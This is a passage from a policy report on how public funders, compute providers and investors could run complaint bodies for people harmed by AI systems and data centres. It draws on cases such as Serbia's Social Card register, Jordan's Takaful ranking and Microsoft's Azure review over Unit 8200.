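According to the Inspection Panel's *Notice of Registration of a Request for Inspection* (2024), the complainants alleged that the register overstated people's income, in some cases more than fivefold, and counted seasonal wages that a separate law exempts. Social workers could not correct the entries. People learned only by word of mouth that they had lost a benefit. Those who appealed had 15 days to collect evidence and usually received nothing during the months that followed. The government also refused to release the algorithm.

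The complainants put the number of people affected at about 44,000. SOLIDAR's *Social Rights Monitor* gives the same figure for everyone who had lost financial assistance by March 2024, so the figure probably includes some people who no longer qualified. The A 11 Initiative has since raised its count to nearly 60,000. Neither figure shows how many of the decisions were wrong.

The Bank's management denied that the register is an AI system that decides who gets benefits. It described the register as a platform that gathers existing data for welfare offices, which then apply eligibility rules from other laws. Bank staff had earlier credited the register with exposing wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments. But if social workers really cannot overrule a wrong entry, it makes little difference to someone who has lost their income whether the software or the office formally made the decision.

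The World Bank supported the register through a development policy loan, which is paid into a government's general budget after the government carries out agreed reforms. Passing the Social Card law was one of the eight reforms required for the €82.6 million loan. The Bank approved the loan in April 2021, two months after the law appeared in the official gazette, and paid it in full that December. Welfare offices were still adopting the register in 2023, when the Bank had no loan money left to withhold.

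The complaint nearly failed on procedure. The A 11 Initiative filed it on the last day the rules allowed, and the Panel could not tell whether management had had a fair chance to respond. Amnesty International, which advised the complainants, had reported in *Trapped by Automation* that it approached the Bank five times without an answer. Management said it had only been copied into emails to the Serbian government. The Panel suspended the case for almost five months so that the two sides could meet. If it had rejected the complaint, the complainants would have been too late to file again.

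After the Panel registered the complaint, management replied that the alleged harm was unrelated to the law or the register. The Panel visited Serbia and, on 12 November 2024, recommended that the board authorise an investigation into two of the allegations, the wrongful loss of benefits and the slow, inaccessible appeals. The proposed investigation would have examined only whether staff had properly assessed if the register could have a significant social impact, because the Bank's environmental and social standards apply to projects and not to policy loans.

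Directors normally have ten working days to object to a Panel recommendation like this one, but it stayed open for 13 months. The Inspection Panel's *Public Sector Efficiency and Green Recovery DPL* describes "several informal interactions prompted by Board members", after which management offered a set of actions in May 2025. In October the Panel's chair deferred the decision. Management reported on its progress on 4 December, the Panel withdrew its recommendation, and the board closed the case two weeks later.

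Management had held workshops with civil society groups, supported training for officials who oversee the register's users, and paid for studies of Serbian social assistance. It also pointed to compulsory training on social risks for its own staff. Better-trained officials may well help more families than a report on what Bank staff did in 2021 would have. But none of the actions the Panel listed restores a benefit, reopens a decision or publishes the algorithm, and the six complainants lost the chance of a finding they could have used elsewhere.

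They may still get more from other institutions. The European Commission, which assesses Serbia's progress towards joining the EU, has told the government to respond to a Council of Europe anti-racism body's 2024 recommendations on how the system makes decisions. The Commission's leverage comes from Serbia's hope of membership, so it does not end when a loan is paid out.

### A census in Ecuador

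Seven leaders of six Ecuadorian organisations complained to the Panel in September 2024 about the country's 2022 census. They alleged that it had undercounted or misclassified indigenous people, Afro-Ecuadorians, Montubios (a rural people of the coast) and LGBTI+ people, who could lose public services and other benefits as a result. The alleged harm would come from decisions that other people made using the census data, and complaints about AI will often raise the same problem.

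The Bank had paid for the census with an ordinary project loan, so its full environmental and social standards applied. The complaint still did not get as far as the Serbian one. In January 2025 the board accepted the Panel's advice not to investigate. According to the Inspection Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate* (2025), the main reason was that the Panel could not directly attribute the alleged harm to anything the Bank had done or failed to do. Officials do not base policy on census data alone, so any harm was unlikely to result directly from the census.

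The Bank Information Center (2026) objects that Ecuador's government uses census figures to distribute money for health, education and social services by population. It also points out that the Panel itself saw "a potential plausible link" between failures in carrying out the census and the alleged undercounting. The second point is a good objection, but it concerns the link between the Bank and the count, and the Panel mostly doubted the link between the count and the loss.

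The Panel's reasoning would be dangerous in a body for AI funders. Software that scores people for credit, flags them for fraud or ranks them for housing is usually only one input to a decision that an official signs. If the official's role were enough to break the connection between the system and the harm, a funder could defeat almost any complaint by pointing to the official. A better test would be whether the system made the harmful decision materially more likely.

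### Jordan's ranking of the poor

Jordan launched its Takaful programme in 2019 with World Bank support. The programme pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs it, first checks that applicants are Jordanian and below the poverty line. The agency cannot afford to pay everyone who qualifies, so an algorithm ranks the remaining households on 57 indicators of income and wealth, using an online questionnaire and data from 37 agencies. The programme covered 120,000 households in 2022.

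Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, more than half of them with people who had applied for help, and finds that the indicators often misjudge poverty. High electricity and water use can make a family look better off, but *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, notes that almost 75% of low- to middle-income households in a 2020 survey lived in badly insulated flats. Owning a car less than five years old automatically excludes a family, and owning an older one lowers its chances. A woman in one of Jordan's poorest villages thought her family had lost its payments in 2022 because of their car, which they used to fetch water. The formula also ignores household members who are not Jordanian, so it undercounts the family of a Jordanian woman whose husband and children are foreign.

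The Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty in Jordan. Both sides could be right, since a ranking can direct money to the poor fairly well on average and still misjudge thousands of families. Seventy interviews can show how the errors happen but not how common they are. Human Rights Watch asked the government to publish the share of eligible families that the algorithm leaves out, which would settle much of the argument. The Fund refused to release even the full list of indicators and their weights.

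A rejected applicant would have trouble showing harm against the Inspection Panel's baseline, because without Takaful the family would presumably have received no payment either. For programmes that ration help, a complaint body should compare what happened with what the applicant would have received if the programme had applied its own rules correctly.

That change would not address Human Rights Watch's main objection, which is to ranking the poor at all. It wants benefits for all children and for everyone who is old, disabled or out of work, and cites an estimate that a modest package would cost Jordan 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of national income. A compliance investigation cannot decide whether benefits should be targeted, because a lender that prefers targeting breaks no rule. The Bank has made loans for similar systems to eight of its ten borrowing countries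 in the Middle East and North Africa, so a complaint body could do more by publishing general advice than by handling one case at a time.

### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres are physical projects, which makes them easier for complaint bodies to deal with. The World Bank Group has a programme to finance them. The IFC lends to operators and buys shares in them, the Bank lends to governments that want to use commercial cloud services, and MIGA insures investors, according to the World Bank's *Data Infrastructure for AI* (2026). The IFC has lent $100 million to Raxio, a company building data centres from Ethiopia to Angola (Zawya, *World Bank backs Africa digital data push with $100mln Raxio deal*). It also provided early finance that commercial lenders would not offer for a 300-megawatt campus in Johor, Malaysia, one of the largest in any emerging market.

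In *AI, Data Centers, and Potable Water* (Lopez, 2025), Accountability Counsel warned that development lenders' investments in AI data centres were booming while the centres' need for drinking water strained communities. A search in December 2026 found no complaint about a data centre at any lender's complaint body. One may exist, since the bodies' registers have gaps. Many of the sites are also too new to have done much harm.

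The Johor campus shows how large a water dispute could be. Running at full power around the clock, it would use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours a day. Assuming its cooling system evaporated one litre per kilowatt-hour, it would need 7.2 million litres a day, as much as 36,000 people using 200 litres each. A system that recirculates its water could need far less, so neighbours have most to gain by complaining before the company buys the cooling equipment.

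In mediation, neighbours could ask the company to switch to treated wastewater, publish its meter readings, deepen their wells or stop drawing water in a drought. A compliance investigation could establish that the IFC never checked whether the wells could cope. Neither process could cancel the water permit, because that is up to the national authorities.

Electricity use is harder to challenge through a complaint. If a data centre raises everyone's electricity bill slightly, no household loses much, and the utility sets the price. A power station or transmission line built solely for the data centre is easier to challenge, because the IFC's standards also apply to facilities that a project needs to run and that nobody would otherwise have built. But a complaint is unlikely to shrink the project. The IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* identifies power capacity as the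 main driver of construction costs, so by the time anyone complains, the owner will have most of its money tied up in that capacity. The owner would probably make concessions on noise or cooling first.

Land complaints would most resemble the lenders' existing cases, and complainants could seek replacement plots or better compensation. These complaints would probably involve fewer families than those about dams, since the Johor campus covers only about 29 hectares. A government may have cleared the land before the lender got involved, in which case the lender will say the evictions were not part of its project.

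Ownership can change quickly too. Vantage Data Centers has taken over the Johor campus from Yondr, the company that began it. If a new owner repays the IFC with money from commercial banks, the CAO's time limit for complaints starts to run, perhaps before the neighbours notice any harm.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union intends to build much larger computing centres. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, plans seven AI gigafactories for about €30 billion, or more than €4 billion each. The EU also plans Data Centre Acceleration Zones. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the research group SOMO fears these zones could bypass environmental assessments and local consultation. Where neighbours could complain would depend on who funded the project.

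If the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, financed an AI gigafactory, neighbours could complain to its Complaints Mechanism, which handled 94 cases in 2025 and closed 62, according to the EIB's *Complaints Mechanism Annual Report 2025*. Accountability Console's *A Guide to the EIB Complaints Mechanism (EIB-CM)* explains the office's new rules, which have applied since 1 October 2026.

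The EIB's complaint rules are better than the Inspection Panel's in some respects. Investigators check whether the project met the EIB's standards as well as whether the bank's staff did their job, and they can recommend remedies. A single person can complain. An environmental group can complain about damage to nature without showing that its members were harmed, which would help if a gigafactory drained a wetland with no one living nearby. One of the EIB's standards covers climate change, so a complaint could address a data centre's emissions as well as its water use.

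Timing is the main weakness. Complaints about a project that the EIB has not yet approved go to the bank's own project team, and the case closes when the team replies. Management must tell the board about such complaints before the board votes, and people can complain again after approval, but by then the site and probably the cooling system are fixed. At the Inspection Panel, they could have had a full case before approval.

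The new rules also narrowed the mechanism's remit to complaints about environmental and social harm or access to information. People with other complaints about poor administration can go to the European Ombudsman, an independent official elected by the European Parliament to investigate EU institutions. Poor administration includes unfairness, undue delay, secrecy and an institution's failure to follow its own rules. The Ombudsman cannot investigate companies or national governments, and EU institutions do not have to accept its recommendations.

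The EIB has long treated the Ombudsman as a second tier for people unhappy with how the bank's own office handled their complaint. The EIB's *Complaints Mechanism Policy* calls this arrangement unique among multilateral development institutions. It deals with a problem that the Cambodian microfinance case exposed at the IFC, because the EIB's directors cannot tell the Ombudsman how to read the bank's rules, though they can still ignore its recommendations.

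The table applies both routes to five imagined complaints about a gigafactory.

| Complaint | EIB's Complaints Mechanism, if the EIB lends | European Ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours' wells run dry | Can review the project and the bank | Can review only how EU bodies acted |
| The EIB will not release its water assessment | Can review | Can review, normally after the EIB has |
| A Commission official with a conflict of interest favoured one bidder | Cannot review | Can review |
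| A national agency approved the site without consulting anyone | Can review whether the project met the EIB's consultation standard | Cannot review the agency |
| A model trained there gives dangerous medical advice | Doubtful, as no standard covers models | Only if an EU body broke a duty of its own |

If a gigafactory's money comes only from the Commission, national governments and private companies, the European Investment Bank (EIB) complaints mechanism has no jurisdiction. Residents could then complain to the Ombudsman about the Commission's part and challenge the permit in national courts, but no one could investigate the funders together. The EU could close this gap at little cost by requiring every gigafactory that takes public money to accept the EIB mechanism's jurisdiction, whether or not the EIB has lent to it.

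The EIB Group also funds AI less visibly, through its European Investment Fund, which puts money into venture capital funds that invest in young companies. Complaints may cover projects financed through such funds, and one of the EIB's standards requires projects to address the risk of discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a start-up's biased hiring software could therefore try the Complaints Mechanism, if they could find out who had invested in the start-up.

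### Research agencies and state investors

National research agencies are further from the lenders' model. In the United States, inspectors general look into fraud, waste and misconduct with grant money, and ethics boards review federally funded research on people to protect the participants. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers, so their review does not cover harm to someone years later from a product that came out of a grant.

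That limit is reasonable, because thousands of researchers may build on one mathematical method, and an agency that had to answer for all of them would probably stop funding anything interesting. The case for a complaint route is much stronger when an agency pays to deploy a system, for example in a hospital trial of diagnostic software, or gives a developer a large share of a public supercomputer. In both cases the agency knows what it is paying for and can set conditions.

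Sovereign funds, which invest a country's savings, have faced complaints through the OECD's National Contact Points. Norway's state fund held less than 1% of POSCO, a South Korean steel company whose planned plant in the Indian state of Odisha threatened to displace thousands of people. Campaigners complained about both the company and the fund. In 2013 the Norwegian Contact Point found that the fund's manager had broken the OECD Guidelines by refusing to cooperate and by having no strategy for human rights risks other than child labour.

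The finding matters for AI because sovereign funds own small stakes in most of the large technology companies. It established that a small shareholder can owe some care to the people a company affects, but the Contact Point could not make the fund remedy any harm. A sovereign fund that wanted to go further could let its complaint body examine how it used its votes and meetings with management, and leave remedies to investors with more influence.

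### One employee for $205 billion

The US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which replaced the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, shows how a public funder can have good rules on complaints and still achieve little with them. Congress required a complaint body when it created the agency in 2018, but the board did not approve the body's procedures until December 2024. The procedures closely follow the CAO's policy. Amoako and Pearson (2024), in *New DFC Accountability Mechanism Procedures Include Stronger Provisions on Remedy*, praised the body's power to recommend specific remedies and management's duty to consult the affected communities. They criticised the procedures for not allowing complaints before the board approves a project, and for not requiring the agency's chief executive, who sits on the board and runs the management under investigation, to step aside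 when the board makes decisions about the complaint body.

The first test was another case about Bridge, the Kenyan school chain. The agency's predecessor had lent Bridge $10 million in 2013. In 2024, four young women who had survived sexual abuse at Bridge schools as children complained. In March 2025 the investigators concluded that the agency had failed to identify, assess and monitor the risk of abuse, and that this had contributed to the harm. They recommended that the agency work with the survivors and consider compensation. *DFC’s Accountability Mechanism Must Be Strong Enough to Hold DFC Accountable* (Mutua, 2026) reports that management took more than a year to respond, and that the plan the board approved on 17 April 2026 contained no remedy for the survivors, whom management had not consulted.

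Mutua works for Accountability Counsel, which campaigns on the case, but a comparison with the IFC supports her criticism. After similar findings about Bridge, the IFC agreed to pay for a programme for survivors.

The agency's complaint body also ended its 2025 financial year with one employee, its director, despite a record number of eligible complaints. In December 2025 Congress renewed the agency for six years and kept the complaint body. It also raised the agency's investment limit from $60 billion to $205 billion and made it easier for the agency to invest in rich countries (Amoako 2026, *DFC’s Larger Scope Requires A Larger Commitment to Accountability*). The agency could therefore finance many more data centres. Its board must also report to Congress on whether to move the complaint body into the office of the agency's inspector general.

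That move could protect the body's staff, since an inspector general has an established office and some distance from management. But inspectors general mainly look for fraud and waste, and mediating between a village and a company takes different skills. A fixed charge on the portfolio would do more to protect the staff. At 0.01% a year, a full portfolio of $205 billion would yield $20.5 million, more than the CAO spends. The agency has since appointed a new director to the body, who will first need staff.

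### What a public funder should decide before it pays

A public funder should pay for a policy change in stages. If the World Bank had divided the Serbian loan equally among its eight reforms, the Social Card law would have accounted for about €10.3 million. The Bank could have held back half of that for two years, until an independent sample had shown how many people the register wrongly cut off. This would have given the Bank a reason to look for errors and the government a reason to correct them. The government may dislike waiting, and a poor country in a budget crisis may not be able to wait. For those countries, the funder could pay in full and attach the condition to the next loan instead.

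The funder also has to decide which of its payments the complaint body will cover. Excluding basic research is sensible, but the exclusion should depend on how the work is used, not on what the funder calls the grant. Funding for a system that makes or informs decisions about real people should be covered, even if the contract calls it a pilot. Grants of computing above some threshold, perhaps $10 million, should be covered too. Policy loans should be covered in the same way as project loans, and the funder should write down before it pays what the new law could do to people whose data are wrong.

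Management should have a chance to settle a complaint before an investigation, but it should have to act quickly and offer something to the complainants themselves. In the Serbian case, this could have meant asking the government to recheck the six people's files by hand, and then a random sample of other refusals. A workshop on lessons learned is useful, but it should not be enough to stop an investigation. If the complainants reject the offer, the complaint body should publish its reasons before closing the case.

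A research council that gives out small grants, or a city that buys one benefits system, is too small to run its own complaint body. It could share one with other public funders in the same country, or pay the national ombudsman to do the work. An ombudsman is harder for the funder to control and already knows how to deal with wronged citizens, but usually has nobody who can test a model and no authority over the companies that build it. The funder can provide that authority by writing contracts that require every supplier to open its records to the ombudsman. Hiring testers will cost more than changing contracts, and a government that buys software for several ministries could reasonably ask each of them to contribute.

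## Compute providers

A public funder usually knows what it is paying for, because its staff wrote the contract for the benefits system or data centre. A company that rents out computing may know little about what its customers do with it, and has often promised not to look. But it can close a customer's account far faster than a lender can call in a loan. A complaint body at a compute provider would therefore have a strong sanction available but little evidence on which to base it.

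### What the provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and conversations to work out what large and small providers record about their customers. The table summarizes their results.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Yes | Often |
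| Type of hardware rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code and data, including prompts | Normally not | The customer controls it |

A provider can probably tell whether a very large customer is training a model or running a finished one, but it needs to combine several signals, such as the hardware used, the hours of use and the network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

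A compute provider's records do not show what a customer uses the computing for. A hospital analysing scans and a police force identifying faces in a crowd could rent the same chips for the same hours and get the same bill. If someone complains about the police force, the provider can check whether the force has an account, how much computing it uses and whether the dates match the complaint. These checks can support a complaint that already has other evidence, but they will rarely prove one.

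A provider that sells access to a ready-made model can see more of what its customers do than one that rents out bare machines, because prompts pass through its own systems. It can screen them automatically if its contracts allow that. But Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that identity checks suit a few large customers on long contracts, not many small and often automated requests. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run.

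Confidential computing could narrow the gap. It uses a protected part of the chip to let a customer prove something about its work, such as which model it is running, without revealing the rest. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models in use and found that big providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen. None was adequate against a state with strong technical skills that runs the system itself. A complaint body could still ask an ordinary company for this kind of proof, but it should not expect much from a military.

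### Warning, limiting and cutting off

Heim and colleagues consider it highly feasible for a provider to close an account, and providers do it routinely. Providers cannot yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Without closing the account, a provider can also ask the customer for an explanation, set a date for a change, refuse to supply more machines, or disable one service and leave the others running.

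A provider's leverage, unlike a lender's, lasts as long as the service does. It may even grow, because a customer that has built its software around one cloud finds it expensive to leave. But the provider can also depend on the customer. A provider that earns a fifth of its revenue from one developer will hesitate to threaten it, especially if it also owns shares in the developer.

Cutting off service can harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a developer's model summarises medical records for 300 clinics, and one other customer uses it to write threatening messages. If the cloud company disconnects the developer, the clinics lose their software too. The developer can see its own accounts, so the cloud company should give it a few days to remove the abuser and disconnect it only if it fails to do so. The company's rules should state in advance what happens if the developer misses the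 deadline, so that the threat is believable.

Disconnecting a customer also ends the provider's influence over it, much as early repayment ends a lender's influence over a borrower. If nobody is in immediate danger, the provider should first seek agreement on a repair and disconnect the customer only if that fails.

### The routes that exist now

Large cloud companies run abuse desks, where anyone can report spam, phishing or an attack coming from a rented machine. These desks work fairly well for harm that leaves a technical trace, such as an internet address, but a job applicant rejected by scoring software has no such trace to report. Like a project's own grievance desk, an abuse desk answers to management, and its staff do not ask whether the provider should have sold the service.

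An abuse desk applies the provider's terms of use. Microsoft (2025) says its terms require customers to adopt practices such as human oversight and access controls, and prohibit any use of its cloud and AI services that inflicts harm on people or organisations. Customers make these broad promises, so an investigator would also need a rule for the provider's own staff, for example that they check a high-risk customer's use before selling to it and once a year afterwards.

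Employees sometimes know things that are not in the company's records. An engineer who helps a customer move its data, for example, may learn what the data are. Staff hotlines usually lead to the legal or compliance department, which answers to the same executives who approved the sale. Development banks' complaint bodies are designed for affected communities, not bank staff. A compute provider's complaint body should also accept confidential information from employees, even though they are not the people harmed, and its rules should forbid the company from retaliating against them.

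Governments have put most of their effort into identity checks, an idea that comes from banking. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024), as instructed by an earlier executive order, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized firms, which would presumably pay more per customer than Amazon for a formal checking programme. The consultation closed that April. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* records the proposal as not enacted.

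The US government has since gone further through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

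BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, added identity checks to the conditions for selling certain chips to China. To have a licence application considered on its merits, the exporter must certify that the buyer will screen remote users rigorously, and must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million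 units of processing performance, or roughly 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 units each. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Congress may add to this. The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January, and at the end of July it was waiting for a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026).

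By late 2026, US rules give providers strong reasons to ask where a big customer's parent company has its headquarters, but they do not require anyone to ask what the customer does to other people. An American company that makes software for landlords could rent the same 570 chips to screen tenants unfairly without falling under the November rule. Checks on who owns a customer would still leave records that a complaint body could use, since a complainant may know only the name of a shell company.

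### Cloud companies as regulators

In 2024 Heim and colleagues made the fullest academic case for giving cloud companies a role in regulating AI. Governments were starting to write rules for the most powerful AI models but had little way to check whether developers obeyed them. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers report and restrict customers that break the rules. They compared these duties to those of airlines, which must check passengers' identities, and banks, which must watch for money laundering. They limited the proposal to the most powerful systems so that it would affect few customers, and warned that it needed wide international adoption because developers could otherwise move elsewhere.

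Their main example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for providers to report foreign customers that train highly capable models. President Trump has since revoked it. Ansari argues that oversight tied to the computing used in training misses abilities that developers add later, by letting a model reason for longer, connecting it to tools, or compressing it to run on ordinary machines. Models with downloadable weights can also run on hardware that no cloud company controls. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) still describes cloud-level monitoring as somewhat promising, but questions whether dangerous uses will keep using enough computing to stand out.

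These problems arise when a provider has to find the dangerous customer among thousands. A complaint body has an easier task, because the complainant tells it where to look. It needs the record-keeping and enforcement that Heim and colleagues described, but much less of the detection. In the 2024 scheme the provider watches customers on behalf of the government, whereas a complaint body would also examine the provider on behalf of the people harmed.

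### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure, its cloud service. The first review followed press reports and concerns from employees and the public that Israel was using Azure and Microsoft's AI to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm it hired interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of use. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

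On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, had been using Azure to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (summarised in Human Rights Watch, 2025). According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit kept the recordings in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

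Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from an independent consultancy, and promised to publish the factual findings. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some for cloud storage and AI, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The outside review was still under way, according to SC Media.

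The reviewers worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and never opened the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

Smith based the review on two principles: Microsoft does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not read customers' content in such investigations. Both are reasonable, but together they mean Microsoft may be able to enforce the first only when an outsider discovers a breach. The two reviews both drew on the company's own documents, and they most likely reached different results because the newspaper had told the second reviewers what to look for.

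The cut-off came 50 days, or about 36 working days, after the *Guardian*'s article. The Inspection Panel's timetable allows 67 working days before an investigation is even authorised, so a complaint body that copied the lenders' deadlines would have slowed the response.

But a complaint body like those at development banks would have investigated Microsoft's own conduct, which Smith's message barely addresses. It would have asked what the account managers and engineers understood about the project, whether anyone assessed the risk before the sale, and why the first review missed it. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the answers would help determine whether Microsoft contributed to the surveillance, and so owes the people affected a remedy, or was only linked to it through a customer. Access Now and other human rights groups wrote privately to the company and later published their letter. A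 complaint body would have had to answer such a letter by a fixed date.

It would also have given the people under surveillance a way to complain without going through a newspaper. They could hardly have used it before August, because making a phone call doesn't reveal where a military stores the recording. Until then, an inquiry based on the earlier press reports, opened without a complainant, would have been more realistic. After August, a Palestinian whose calls were probably in the collection could have asked what Microsoft would do about it. In his message, Smith offers those people nothing beyond the cut-off.

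No complaint body could have recovered the recordings. Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such a body also could not have questioned Israeli officers, ordered the unit to delete anything or ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful. The development banks' complaint bodies have the same limits with borrowing governments.

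Preserving evidence would also have been awkward. Investigators normally want a customer's files kept, but here the harm was that the files existed, and the people recorded presumably wanted them destroyed. The body could have avoided the problem by preserving only Microsoft's own records, which were enough to justify the cut-off.

### A draft procedure

A provider could run its complaint body on the following timetable. The time limits are shorter than the lenders' because customers and data can move quickly.

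| Step | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Same day | The provider freezes its own bills, contracts, support records and emails about the customer |
| Sorting | 5 working days | The head of the body treats the case as urgent or ordinary, or declines it |
| Customer's reply | 10 working days | The customer answers a summary that does not identify the complainant |
| Interim measures | 2 working days | Management accepts or refuses a recommendation to limit a service, with reasons |
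| Investigation | 20 working days if urgent, 60 if not | The body decides whether the provider broke its rules and whether that contributed to the harm |
| Publication | 60 days after the board gets the report | The report appears whether or not the board has responded |

An urgent case would take at most 35 working days from sorting to report, about as long as Microsoft needed.

**Who may complain.** Anyone who says a customer's use of the service has harmed them, or is likely to, could complain, alone or through a representative. They would not need to prove that the operator uses this provider, because outsiders rarely can. The body could also open a case on credible information from journalists, researchers or staff. When a chatbot harms a user, the developer should normally look at the problem first, since it can read the conversation. The body would pass the complaint to the developer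 if the user agrees, and keep its own case open for 20 working days in case the developer does not act. Neighbours of the provider's data centres could also complain to the body, with mediation as the first step.

Confirming that a company is a compute provider's customer can reveal a trade secret, so the complaint body would acknowledge every complaint in the same words. It would confirm the relationship only if that is already public, if the customer agrees, or if the report cannot be understood without it. Investigators would read the provider's business records but not the customer's content. A customer that wants to clear its name could let an outside expert inspect its system and report only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the system stores recordings of phone calls. Refusing should not count as proof of wrongdoing, but the provider may stop serving a customer that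 will not answer a serious allegation.

If notifying the customer would lead it to destroy evidence or hunt for the complainant, an outside lawyer chosen by neither management nor the customer could allow the complaint body to delay the notice by up to 20 working days.

**What to publish.** The finding about the provider should always be published. The customer should be named only if the body has found a breach of the terms of use and the customer has had a chance to reply, or if the case is already public. A yearly table should list the number of complaints, the kinds of harm, the services limited and the recommendations that management refused. If a court or government forbids the provider to publish something, the report should disclose that a passage is missing, if the law allows it.

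Nobody should be able to change the body's findings. Management would decide whether to limit or close an account, because it would be accountable for any breach of contract. If management rejected the body's recommendation, the board would have 15 working days to decide and would publish its reasons. Sales executives responsible for the customer should take no part. Smith told the ministry of the decision before he wrote to staff, and a procedure should require this unless a warning would put someone in danger.

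### Objections

Customers may fear that a complaint body will lead their cloud company to spy on them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reports that critics have judged even identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. General monitoring would also flag many innocent customers. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 business customers do something seriously harmful, and an automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 harmful customers and about 100 innocent ones, so more than 90% of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. A complaint body would look only at the few customers somebody has given a reason to examine, and would not inspect their content. However, it would miss harm that nobody reports.

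A company could use the procedure to get a competitor disconnected on the day of a product launch. A provider's complaint body should refuse such complaints, as the CAO does. It should also leave claims over lost sales to the courts and ask that each complaint include at least one affected person, whose identity it can keep secret. The provider should not suspend service on an allegation alone unless waiting would put someone's life or liberty at risk. Those urgent suspensions will occasionally be mistakes, so the provider should compensate customers it wrongly suspends.

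The Unit 8200 case is good evidence for the objection that customers will go elsewhere. A refused customer can also split its work among several suppliers or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Moving is harder for a developer that needs tens of thousands of the newest chips at once, since few suppliers have that many, but stored data and small models move easily. Providers could share confirmed findings with each other, and according to Heim and colleagues they already exchange information about fraud. But a shared list could become a blacklist, so it should include only findings that the customer has had a chance to answer, and entries should expire after perhaps two years.

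The investigation can continue after a customer leaves, because it is about the provider's conduct and the provider still has its own records. This is an advantage over a process that covers only whether the customer broke the terms of use, where little is left to decide once the account is closed.

The most serious objection is that a few companies already decide who gets access to computing, and a complaint body would encourage them to use that power more often. Campaigners or governments could use complaints to press a provider to disconnect a newspaper or an opposition party. But the companies have this power even without a complaint body, and management can currently use it without giving reasons to anyone. The complaint body should therefore also hear customers who believe a provider cut them off unfairly, and publish how often it sides with them, so that disconnections and refusals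 to disconnect are equally open to scrutiny.

A provider's own complaint body is only a partial answer, because it cannot make the provider less dominant. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that competition authorities examine the whole AI supply chain, and a complaint body is no substitute for that. The paper also recommends that everyone affected by an AI-supported decision have an identifiable person to appeal to, so that responsibility is not lost among developer, cloud company, employer and public authority. Providers could help by adopting a rule that whichever company receives a complaint first keeps it open until another has accepted it in writing.

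## Investors and commercial banks

A cloud company can disconnect a developer within days, but an investor or a bank can't take its money back that quickly. Its other options depend on its contract and on whether the developer will soon need more money. A complaint body could therefore reasonably ask much more of some private funders than of others.

### Who has leverage over a developer

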